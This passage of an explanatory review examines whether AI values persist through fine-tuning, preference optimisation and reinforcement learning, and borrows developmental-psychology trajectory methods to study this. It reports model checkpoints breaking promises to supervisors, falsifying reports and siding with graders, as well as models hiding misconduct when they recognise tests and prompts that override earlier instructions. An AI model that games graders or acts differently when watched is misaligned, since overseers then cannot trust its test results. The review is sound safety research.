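agreement = n_1 / (n_1 + n_2),

where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of the model's answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees equally with both groups.

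On questions the training data covered, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the data came from one group, for instance, the model typically agreed with that group more than 70% of the time. Paths ending in GRPO exaggerated it least. On questions outside the training data, the models moved in the same direction but by less.

Liu and colleagues then tried to undo learned preferences. They made 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring any copy back to 0.5, as long as each group supplied between 40% and 60% of the new data. DPO on evenly split data left the copies close to where they started, and an extreme preference disappeared only if a clear majority of the pairs favoured the other side. When the training included GRPO, no mixture could restore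 balance in some copies, probably because GRPO learns from differences in reward among a model's own answers, and a model that always gives the same answer produces none.

The same preference can seem permanent under GRPO and easy to change under supervised fine-tuning, so researchers who claim that a preference persists have to specify the training method as well as the data.

A model's history also affected how stable its preferences were. The next table covers copies of Llama 3.1 8B that all ended up leaning Democratic but differed after the first stage. It gives the share of their Democratic answers that flipped to the Republican majority's answer when a prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, and when the model was further fine-tuned on Republican answers.

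| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt, two-stage path | Prompt, three-stage path | Fine-tuning, two-stage path | Fine-tuning, three-stage path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 54% | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic | 14% | 11% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican | 2% | 6% | 37% | 83% |

Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic resisted the prompt best but changed most under fine-tuning. Resistance to prompts is therefore poor evidence that a value will survive more training. Models with the same final leaning also differed greatly in stability, and a developer could not have known this without records from the earlier stage. These figures come from one model and one political divide, and some rows may combine only a few checkpoints.

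A new network can also acquire values from training data that does not mention them. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' leanings differed and matched those of their teachers, even when teacher and student came from different model families. A successor with a new base model could therefore inherit some of its predecessor's values if developers train it on the predecessor's output. The experiment does not show that all of the predecessor's values, or the ones developers want, would carry over.

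### Side effects of training a character

The studies so far mostly measured the values that training was likely to affect. *Side Effects of Character Training*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also measured others. In character training, developers write a "constitution", here a list of statements describing a persona, and train a model on answers that fit it. The paper found that most character-trained models acquire the intended values, but that other values change too.

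The experiment used 11 copies of Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on a constitution for a different trait, including goodness, lovingness, humour, sarcasm and deliberate misalignment. The team scored every copy on all 11 traits with the method from *EigenBench* (2025), in which models compare each other's answers to moral dilemmas without knowing which model wrote them. The scores are on an Elo scale, like chess ratings, where a gain of 400 points means ten times as much trust from the judges. On average, a copy gained 156 points on its own trait, or about two and a half times as much trust.

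Goodness was the exception, because training for it added only 15 points and training for any of the other ten traits, even being loving, lowered it. The original model had already been trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, so its goodness score probably had little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. The copy trained for sarcasm gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the copy trained to be misaligned. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because the method gives more weight to judges that score highly on the trait, and a misaligned model may be a bad judge.

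The team also followed one run through its checkpoints as the model became more loving. Much of the gain appeared early in the DPO stage, and some intermediate checkpoints scored higher than the stage's final one. Scores on other traits kept changing, and the score for goodness fell. A developer who tracked only the target trait would have seen it stabilize and might have concluded that the rest of the model's character had too.

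Arora and colleagues found side effects with a different test. Models trained and prompted to express any of the 15 values used more empathetic and validating language. Inducing honesty or empathy made them refuse harmful requests more often, while inducing creativity reduced refusals even more than inducing violence or deception did.

Training can also have beneficial side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. When the conversations covered only health, the model improved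 on 17 tests unrelated to health.

Character training can also change how a model responds to later harmful training. *Context Awareness* fine-tuned personas from the same training pipeline on harmful data. In Qwen2.5 7B, all 11 personas reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. Most did the same in Llama 3.1 8B, but the sarcasm persona greatly increased the rate. Findings about how one model's values respond to training may therefore not apply to another model, even when the training data is identical.

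### Where the studies agree

In all of these studies, the later data and training method largely determined whether values changed. Training also affected answers to survey questions the data did not cover, traits outside the constitution, and behaviour it did not target, such as refusing harmful requests.

Average scores can hide such changes. Kaplan fine-tuned models on harmful and correct advice, then ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of alignment. Self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. OpenAI's researchers found that a model's scores on different alignment tests are only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.107 across their models, so a stable result on one test is weak evidence about most others.

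Two of the studies also suggest that reasoning before answering can make a model's values look more stable. Liu and colleagues' models exaggerated the imbalance in their data much less when they reasoned first. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the harmful share. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the data was harmful, and a shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models' answers and internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Anyone comparing checkpoints should therefore test each one both ways, since a change in the reasoning setting between two tests could hide drift or make a steady model seem to drift.

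### Do larger models hold their values more firmly?

The studies above followed individual models through training. Studies of size mostly compare different models, so their results are cross-sectional, and it is hard to separate the effects of size from those of when and how each model was trained.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 models many choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. Their preferences were clearer and stayed more consistent when the wording changed. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which the largest did less than 1% of the time. A utility function, which gives each outcome a single number for how desirable it is, also described larger models' choices more accurately.

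More coherent answers do not have to come from firmer values. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes but makes a random mistake in each comparison with probability ε. The chance of a circle is

(1 − ε)²ε + (1 − ε)ε² = ε(1 − ε).

Larger models may appear more coherent because they understand the questions better and answer less randomly. If a model's ranking stays the same but its mistakes fall from 10% to 1% of choices, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fall from 9% to about 1% of sets of three options. Two models can also be equally coherent and have opposite preferences. Coherence would make a system's values easier to measure, but a developer would still have to test whether those values last.

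The available comparison for honesty is between releases. OpenAI's researchers tested their models on seven beneficial traits, including truthfulness, and found that the overall score rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. Acceptance of correction remained relatively weak. As with any product line, the trend does not isolate the effect of size on honesty. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later checkpoints in a single o3 training run sided more with what the models believed the grader wanted.

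Evidence suggests that further training may undo alignment more easily in larger models. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that aligned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when trained further. Performance on the alignment task falls quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approaches its earlier behaviour. The tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the same pattern, with larger models' performance declining faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

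Ji and colleagues explain this with an analogy to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the weaker one stretches more. In their theory, a dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness:

|D_i| × ΔKL_i ≈ constant,

where |D_i| is the size of dataset i and ΔKL_i is the change in how far the model's behaviour lies from that dataset. If a model has a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a small amount of new training will disturb its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much. The theory also predicts that more deeply aligned models return faster, because they have moved further from their pretraining behaviour.

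The theory assumes the model learns all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, so the exact ratio should not be taken literally. The experiments' evidence that each model returns to its earlier behaviour is longitudinal, because it tracks change within one network. The finding that larger models return more strongly is cross-sectional, because it compares different networks.

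Liu and colleagues found that stronger preferences were harder to remove with DPO or GRPO, which seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Ji and colleagues studied models returning to behaviour learned in pretraining, while Liu and colleagues pushed models from one group's opinions towards another's, with no reason to think that pretraining favoured the second group's. The training method also matters, since a second round of supervised fine-tuning removed preferences of any strength.

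A 2025 experiment that Kaplan cites is another hint that size does not guarantee stability. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical advice and reported much weaker effects in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. This comparison is also cross-sectional. It may mean that larger models learn more from the same data, whether the data makes them better or worse.

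None of this work tests the largest current models. For a direct test, researchers could train models of several sizes with the same recipe, instil the same value until all of them scored equally, give each the same further training, and compare how quickly their scores changed. They would still have to check that equal scores meant the same thing at every size.

### From one stage to the next

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey set out the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In an example from 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave chat-based safety training to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model then looked aligned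 in chat tests but continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent.

Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the evidence that training one trait changes many others, because an intended improvement can stay narrow while unintended changes spread. The results also depend on the training data, as shown by OpenAI's broad gains and Anthropic's success in improving Claude's conduct by training it to give ethical advice. So "often" seems the right word. A developer cannot assume that good values in one setting will extend to others, and has to test them there.

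When a model's stance stops changing partway through fine-tuning, the current data and method are no longer moving it, but the stance may persist only as long as they stay the same. The Llama model's stated opinions, for example, settled within the first tenth of one training stage but moved in the next, when researchers gave it preference pairs whose responses took different positions on immigration.

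A developer whose model scores well after supervised fine-tuning should test it again after preference optimization and after reinforcement learning, even if the scores had been flat for thousands of steps. Before each stage, it would also help to check whether the new data rewards one side of a value the developer cares about. If it does, the earlier scores mostly describe the model's starting point for that stage; otherwise, there is some reason to expect them to hold through it.

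## Motivations that produce the same behaviour, and tests that are recognised

Suppose a developer tests a model for honesty at every checkpoint and the model always passes. The model may value honesty, or it may seek reward and act honestly because it believes the grader rewards honesty. Both motivations lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so consistently good scores are compatible with either.

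### Why more passes do not help

Let d(x) be the action the developer wants in situation x, and g(x) the action the grader rewards. An aligned model tries to do d(x) and a reward-seeking model tries to do g(x). If the two actions are the same in every test, equally able models of both kinds pass with the same probability p. After n passes, Bayes' rule gives

odds of aligned to reward-seeking = (odds before testing) × (p/p)ⁿ = odds before testing.

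A developer who initially thought the two motivations equally likely should still think so after a thousand passes. However, the passes are evidence against other possibilities, such as that the model lies whenever it can gain from lying.

Training cannot separate the two either. When a model learns the wrong goal, developers can usually add situations in which the right and wrong goals call for different actions. For example, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and moving the coin exposes the mistake. But when developers add situations to train a reward-seeking model, a grader scores its behaviour in those too, and if the model predicts the scores correctly, there is no mistake for training to correct.

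The difference in motivation matters when nobody is grading or the grader makes mistakes. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to detect this difference earlier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. It is specific to the kind of task, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

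### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A developer could wait for cases in which the grader would reward a different response from the one users want. Such cases are rare and differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and the developer has to guess what the model believed about the grader. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only when the model mentions the grader. Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

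An experimenter can instead change the belief, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They chose two behaviours that exclude each other, f and not-f. Most were neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated news articles, memos, papers and other documents about a world in which the grader prefers f and another authority, such as the users, prefers not-f. A second set of documents swapped the preferences.
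3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, which had about 9,200 documents.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and recorded how often each one did f.

If G is the grader, D the other authority and R the rate of f, the result is

gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f).

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

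The team added the second authority because of a problem in their first attempts. If the documents say only that graders like double quotation marks, a model may conclude that users like them too, and adopt them to please users. If the documents also say that users prefer single quotation marks, a wish to please users no longer explains why the model uses double ones.

### What happened during o3's training

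The team applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement-learning run that trained only for capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released.

In the main honesty test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task. It can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task done and the other wanting honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

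| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, but broke its promise after reasoning that graders usually check whether the tests pass. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, its beliefs about the grader again made little difference to its honesty at the early checkpoint and a large difference at the late one.

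Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before fine-tuning, perhaps because any text about honesty makes honesty more prominent. The gap between the two copies is more reliable than the absolute rates, since both were fine-tuned on text about honesty.

For coding style, the team compared four checkpoints on 14 evaluations. It paired four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law) in all six possible ways. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of pair, style feature (three) and direction (two). The average gap in favour of the grader rose in all three pairs that included it, and the probability of an increase rounded to 1.000. In the three pairs without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at acting on whatever they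 read, the gaps in those pairs should have moved as well.

The rise was clear in short programming tasks and in the promise task, but mixed in two of the other evaluations. In a task about an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

### How much weight the result can bear

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three evaluations, it failed for the user-pleasing copy, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The team thinks this copy had learned its aim least well. For a more independent check, they used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding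 tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 86 points in one model, up from 33, and 15 points in the other, up from 2.

The late checkpoint referred to the documents more often in its reasoning, even when that reasoning was no longer than before, and this might explain why the gap grew. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled the documents correctly, and the average gap still grew in all three grader pairs. But this is a weak check, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten evaluations.

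The main weakness is that all the evidence of growth comes from one run of one model line. In growth-curve modelling terms, the study followed a single individual, with four waves for coding style and two for honesty. It can show that reward-seeking grew in this run, but not how much the growth varies between runs. The tasks were also short. Finding no gap in another model would be hard to interpret, because the team had to revise its documents many times before the method worked.

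*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) offers some evidence from other runs, in which models were trained in three environments, with four random seeds each, and were not rewarded for scheming. On average, the measured dependence of compliance on oversight rose from 0.10 to 0.95 in one environment, 0.01 to 0.61 in another and 0.18 to 0.43 in the third. Results varied considerably between seeds (from 0.26 to 0.71 in the third environment), and in some seeds the dependence peaked early and then shrank instead of rising steadily.

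### What an early check would have missed

A developer who accepted o3's early checkpoint and assumed that its motivation would persist would have been wrong about the late checkpoint. Even the contrastive method would have found only a modest gap early on, and projecting that gap forward would have missed most of the later change.

Ordinary test scores could have misled the developer. Promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9% among the copies that believed the grader rewards honesty. If the developer had tested only those copies, the model would have seemed to be becoming more honest, but over the same period its honesty came to depend far more on the grader.

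Scores can also stay level while the reasoning behind them changes. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the same run for "metagaming", which is reasoning about oversight or rewards outside the story of the task. In one test, the model could give a safety board a false copy of its answers to a survey. The misconduct rate ended close to where it began, but the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking and what they would reward. A growth-curve model fitted to the misconduct rate would have had a slope near zero.

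*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay on the LessWrong forum, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming. It also notes that successful cheating remained very rare during this part of training. The first objection is weaker against the contrastive results, which are based on the copies' behaviour rather than on interpretations of their reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

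Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the grader's and users' preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Both o3 checkpoints tended to favour the grader's preferences, but the late checkpoint did not consistently favour them more, so the method could not rank the two. With GPT-5.5, adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose changed gaps of +19 and +40 points to −9 and −5. A prompt that states a conflict between authorities looks like a test, and some transcripts include speculation by the model that it might be a trap.

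This is evaluation awareness, and models already had a good deal of it in 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often work out their exact purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. The best of nine frontier models ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, and 95% of the time when the model in the transcript was acting as an agent.

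*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' ability to recognise tests improves with size along a power law. Stated awareness can also rise while a model's size stays the same. During o3's capabilities training, which included no training on alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model stated awareness of such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

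Comparisons between releases mostly point the same way:

- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treated an audit as a test in a way that affected a choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.
- Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for its predecessor, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告*.
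- Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Models detect more tests than their answers mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a direction in the internal activity of each of six open models that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint of awareness. The internal signal for a particular prompt was also a poor guide to whether the answer would mention a test. In the Olmo 3 models, the distinction was already present after pretraining, became clearer with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed much the same. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the others from real chats, so the direction may partly reflect differences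 in subject or style.

Some tests have become unusable as a result. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios of blackmail, murder and framing because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). More realistic scenarios reduce recognition but don't eliminate it. In the evaluation that 新智元 describes, versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek showed awareness of being tested in 77% to 95% of tests with an obvious safety conflict, and in 25% to 67% when the same kind of test looked like ordinary engineering or research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that some recognition may be unavoidable, since many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to these models.

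### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway, in which case its scores are still valid. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic suppressed such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in some cases saw more misconduct. By contrast, Kaplan cites work from 2026 in which a reasoning model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

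*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but a true description of what the evaluation measured improved the results and a false one made them worse. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Much as in the o3 experiments, the models' behaviour depended on what they believed the test was measuring.

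This kind of sensitivity can also appear from one release to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers only one environment.

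An invented example shows what this could do to a long series of scores. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials when it takes the situation to be real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the developer will measure

rate = a × 2% + (1 − a) × 10%.

If a, the share of tests the system recognises, rises from 20% to 80% over several releases, the measured rate falls from 8.4% to 3.6%, even though the rate in real use stays at 10%. In measurement invariance terms, the intercept has changed with capability.

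Hsu and Arnesen's results show that the bias can also make models look worse than they are. A developer therefore cannot correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount, and needs to measure its effect for each model. cheema complains that Anthropic, in its report on Mythos 5.2, says how common awareness was but gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour.

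### Several informants and observation at home

Children also adjust their answers when they know an adult is assessing them. Psychologists deal with this partly by asking other people. According to *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents*, the accepted standard is to combine reports from adolescents, parents and teachers, because a problem may appear at home but not at school, and because adults may understate problems.

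The informants agree surprisingly little. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* cites an analysis of 341 studies in which the average correlation between informants was 0.28. Agreement was higher for behaviour that is easy to see, and between people who know the child in the same setting, such as two parents. *Does Bullying Occur behind Closed Doors?* notes that informants who disagree may each be giving accurate accounts of different situations.

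High agreement can mislead too. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis* found correlations of about 0.8 between parents and children, but warns that the same family circumstances could have influenced both reports. Write two informants' scores as

y₁ = m + s + e₁ and y₂ = m + s + e₂,

where m is the trait, s is a distortion that both share, and e₁ and e₂ are separate errors. If these are all unrelated, the covariance of the scores is Var(m) + Var(s). More informants of the same kind will average out the separate errors but leave s untouched.

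Outside evaluators such as Apollo, METR and the AI Security Institute are AI's counterpart to the second informant. They can catch a developer's mistakes and bring different scenarios. But they also run tests, and if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, that reaction is an s they share with the developer. They are more like a second parent than a teacher. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

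Studying real use of a model is the counterpart to watching a child at home. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes recent conversations with users, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and lets the new model continue. The setting looks real because most of it comes from real use. Outsiders rarely have such data, so OpenAI has also tried replaying about 100,000 public conversations and comparing the rates of misconduct with those in its private traffic.

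Replayed conversations cover only what people already ask. They contain few chances to sabotage a safety project or seize control of a server, and a more capable model will receive tasks that its predecessor never did. Replayed conversations are still needed even if researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested and adjust for it. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any such measure, whether based on internal activity or written reasoning, must be checked against data from real deployment.

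A language model is harder to assess than a child in one respect, because it may have trained on published descriptions of the tests it will take and forum posts about what the graders look for. The contrastive method works only because such text changes behaviour. Thousands of documents about a grader's preferences, with no examples of behaviour to copy, were enough to produce the gap between 87% and 9%. Ordinary articles about AI tests are a much smaller part of a model's training data, but nobody balances them or tracks what models learn from them.

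### Whether weak models are too simple to pretend

A defender of early checks can reply that all this applies only to sophisticated models. A weak model cannot recognise a test, has no concept of a grader and cannot keep up a pretence, so its good scores should be taken at face value. This is a large part of the reason for testing early.

The evidence partly supports this. The early o3 checkpoint was far less sensitive to beliefs about the grader than the late one, and its output rarely mentioned that it was in an alignment test. Test awareness is also weaker in smaller models. A weak model's good behaviour is therefore less likely to be deliberate pretence.

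However, even early models can seek reward or recognise tests. The early o3 checkpoint already had a gap of 16 points. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, both checkpoints reasoned about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in about 40%. A model can seek reward at this level just by guessing what scores well, without a long-term plan or concealment. In Heidari and colleagues' work, even the base models distinguished tests from conversations internally, although they hardly ever mentioned it in their output. A developer who relies on a model's simplicity has to show that the model is simple in the relevant way.

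If a model is too simple to pretend, that supports only the first condition of the persistence claim, that the early test measured the motivation. It doesn't make it any more certain that the motivation will last through later training. A model with no concept of a grader cannot be reward-seeking, so its honesty must come from something else, perhaps from imitating honest text. Later training can give it that concept and, by rewarding whatever the grader likes, a reason to seek the grader's approval.

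A developer could repeat the contrastive measurement at every stage and track the gap along with the pass rate. A gap that stayed near zero while capability rose would be better evidence of persistence than any number of passes, provided the method had been shown to work on that kind of model and continued to work. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model considered that its implanted beliefs might be false, but the scan could detect only doubts that a model put into words. They are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models, which might notice that someone has edited their beliefs.

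## Latent-class trajectory models

The contrastive test showed reward-seeking growing in one run of o3, and nobody knows whether it would also grow in a second run of the same recipe. A growth-curve model may not answer this if reward-seeking stays steady in most runs and grows in a few. Suppose 95 runs out of 100 have a slope of 0 and five have a slope of 10. The average slope is 0.5, which describes none of them. A bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a slope of 10 or more in fewer than one run in 100,000, rather than one in 20. A latent-class trajectory model can represent such a population because it allows for separate groups.

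### From scores to class membership

Let Y stand for all of one individual's scores over time. The model is

P(Y) = Σ π_k P(Y | class k),

where π_k is the share of the population in class k, and P(Y | class k) is the probability that a member of that class would produce those scores. Software adjusts the shares and the typical courses until the recorded scores are as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an individual belongs to a class:

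P(class k | Y) = π_k P(Y | class k) / Σ π_j P(Y | class j).

In this invented example, a child scores high for behaviour problems at age 4 and again at age 13:

| Class | Share of children | Chance of a high score at 4 | Chance of a high score at 13 | Probability of class after first score | Probability of class after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% | 5% | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Childhood-limited | 15% | 60% | 10% | 52% | 20% |
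| Adolescent-onset | 5% | 10% | 60% | 3% | 7% |
| Persistent | 5% | 80% | 80% | 23% | 70% |

After the first score, the child is more than twice as likely to be in the childhood-limited class as in the persistent one. This reverses only after the second score, nine years later.

Many researchers then assign each child to their most likely class and treat that class as known. Hammerton, Heron and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Mediation Analysis with a Latent Class Exposure*, warn that this ignores uncertainty about class membership and can make links between the classes and later outcomes look weaker than they are. The child in the example would count as fully persistent despite a 30% chance of belonging to another class.

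### Choosing the number of classes

The software cannot say how many classes there are, so researchers fit models with one class, two classes and so on, and compare them. The usual yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N,

where L is the probability of the data under the model, p is the number of estimated parameters and N is the number of individuals. Lower is better in this form, and the second term penalises extra classes. Researchers also look at entropy,

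entropy = 1 − [Σ_i Σ_k (−p_ik ln p_ik)] / (N ln K),

where p_ik is the probability that individual i belongs to class k and K is the number of classes. It is 1 if every membership is certain and 0 if the model cannot separate the classes at all. Finally, they check that the smallest class is not tiny and that each class makes sense.

These criteria can disagree. Bauer, Hammerton and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between developmental timing of child abuse and conduct problem trajectories*, fitted such models to parents' ratings of 10,648 British children between ages 4 and 17:

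| Classes | BIC | Entropy | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57,312 | 0.725 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 57,164 | 0.709 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 57,018 | 0.688 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 56,997 | 0.697 | 0.8% |

Going from four classes to five added five parameters and a penalty of 5 × ln 10,648 = 46 points, but improved the fit by 192 points. Most fit statistics were best with five or six classes. The team kept four because the larger models split the persistent children into a milder and a more severe group, some of the classes were very small, and earlier research had not reported such groups. The team also thought classes this small would be of little use in later analyses.

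These reasons make sense for a study of child abuse, but not for an AI developer. If one training run in a hundred ends badly, a rule against tiny classes would remove the class that matters most. Relying on precedent also makes the next study more likely to find four classes again.

### Whether members of a class may differ

Group-based trajectory models give every member of a class the same underlying course, so members differ only by chance. Growth mixture models let members vary around their class's course, with random intercepts and slopes like those in a growth-curve model. In symbols, the expected score of individual i in class k is

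group-based: a_k + b_k t
growth mixture: (a_k + u_i) + (b_k + v_i) t.

The choice of model affects how many classes appear. If children differ by degrees, a group-based model needs several classes to describe a spread that a growth mixture model might cover with one. But growth mixture models require more decisions, such as whether to let the amount of variation differ between classes. *The trajectories of Demoralization Syndrome and its related factors among elderly patients* compared both options and chose to let it differ because that version fitted better.

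Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer point out in *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (2012) that researchers often read group-based classes as real subpopulations. Daniel Nagin and Richard Tremblay, two of the method's main proponents, wrote in 2001 that this assumption is "unlikely to be strictly correct". They meant the groups to approximate continuous differences, as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth curve.

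### Four courses of conduct problems

Many of these studies draw on the psychologist Terrie Moffitt's theory, which distinguishes two kinds of antisocial young people. In the first kind, problems begin early and persist because difficulties in the child and the surroundings make each other worse. The second kind copy antisocial peers during their teenage years, when they are physically mature but lack adult privileges, and then stop. Later studies added children whose problems fade before adolescence, and found that problems starting in adolescence often continue. The usual four classes are low (the large group with few problems at any age), childhood-limited, adolescent-onset and persistent.

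The size of the persistent class varies enormously between cohorts:

| Cohort | Children | Ages | Classes kept | Persistent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, born 1970 | 15,554 | 5–16 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Pelotas, Brazil, born 2004 | 3,938 | 4–15 | 4 | 3.8% |
| South-west England, born 1991–92 | 10,648 | 4–17 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Flanders, recruited 1999 | 682 | 4–17 | 4 | 25% |

Much of this difference comes from the methods. In *Conduct Problem Trajectories Between Age 4 and 17*, Sentse, Kretschmer and colleagues (2016) had only 4 to 21 Flemish children per wave in the clinical range, too few to analyse, so they divided the scores into quarters. This meant a child could have a high score without being unusual. They kept four classes although the BIC was lower for six, because another test showed no significant improvement beyond four.

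At the other extreme, Girard and Okolikj (2023), in *Trajectories of Mental Health Problems in Childhood and Adult Voting Behaviour*, found a second chronic class, with moderate problems, that contained 22.1% of the children. Counting both chronic classes as persistent would raise the British figure from 1.6% to 23.7%. Four or five classes fitted best at first, but some became empty when the researchers allowed curved trajectories, so they settled on three, none of which was an adolescent-onset class.

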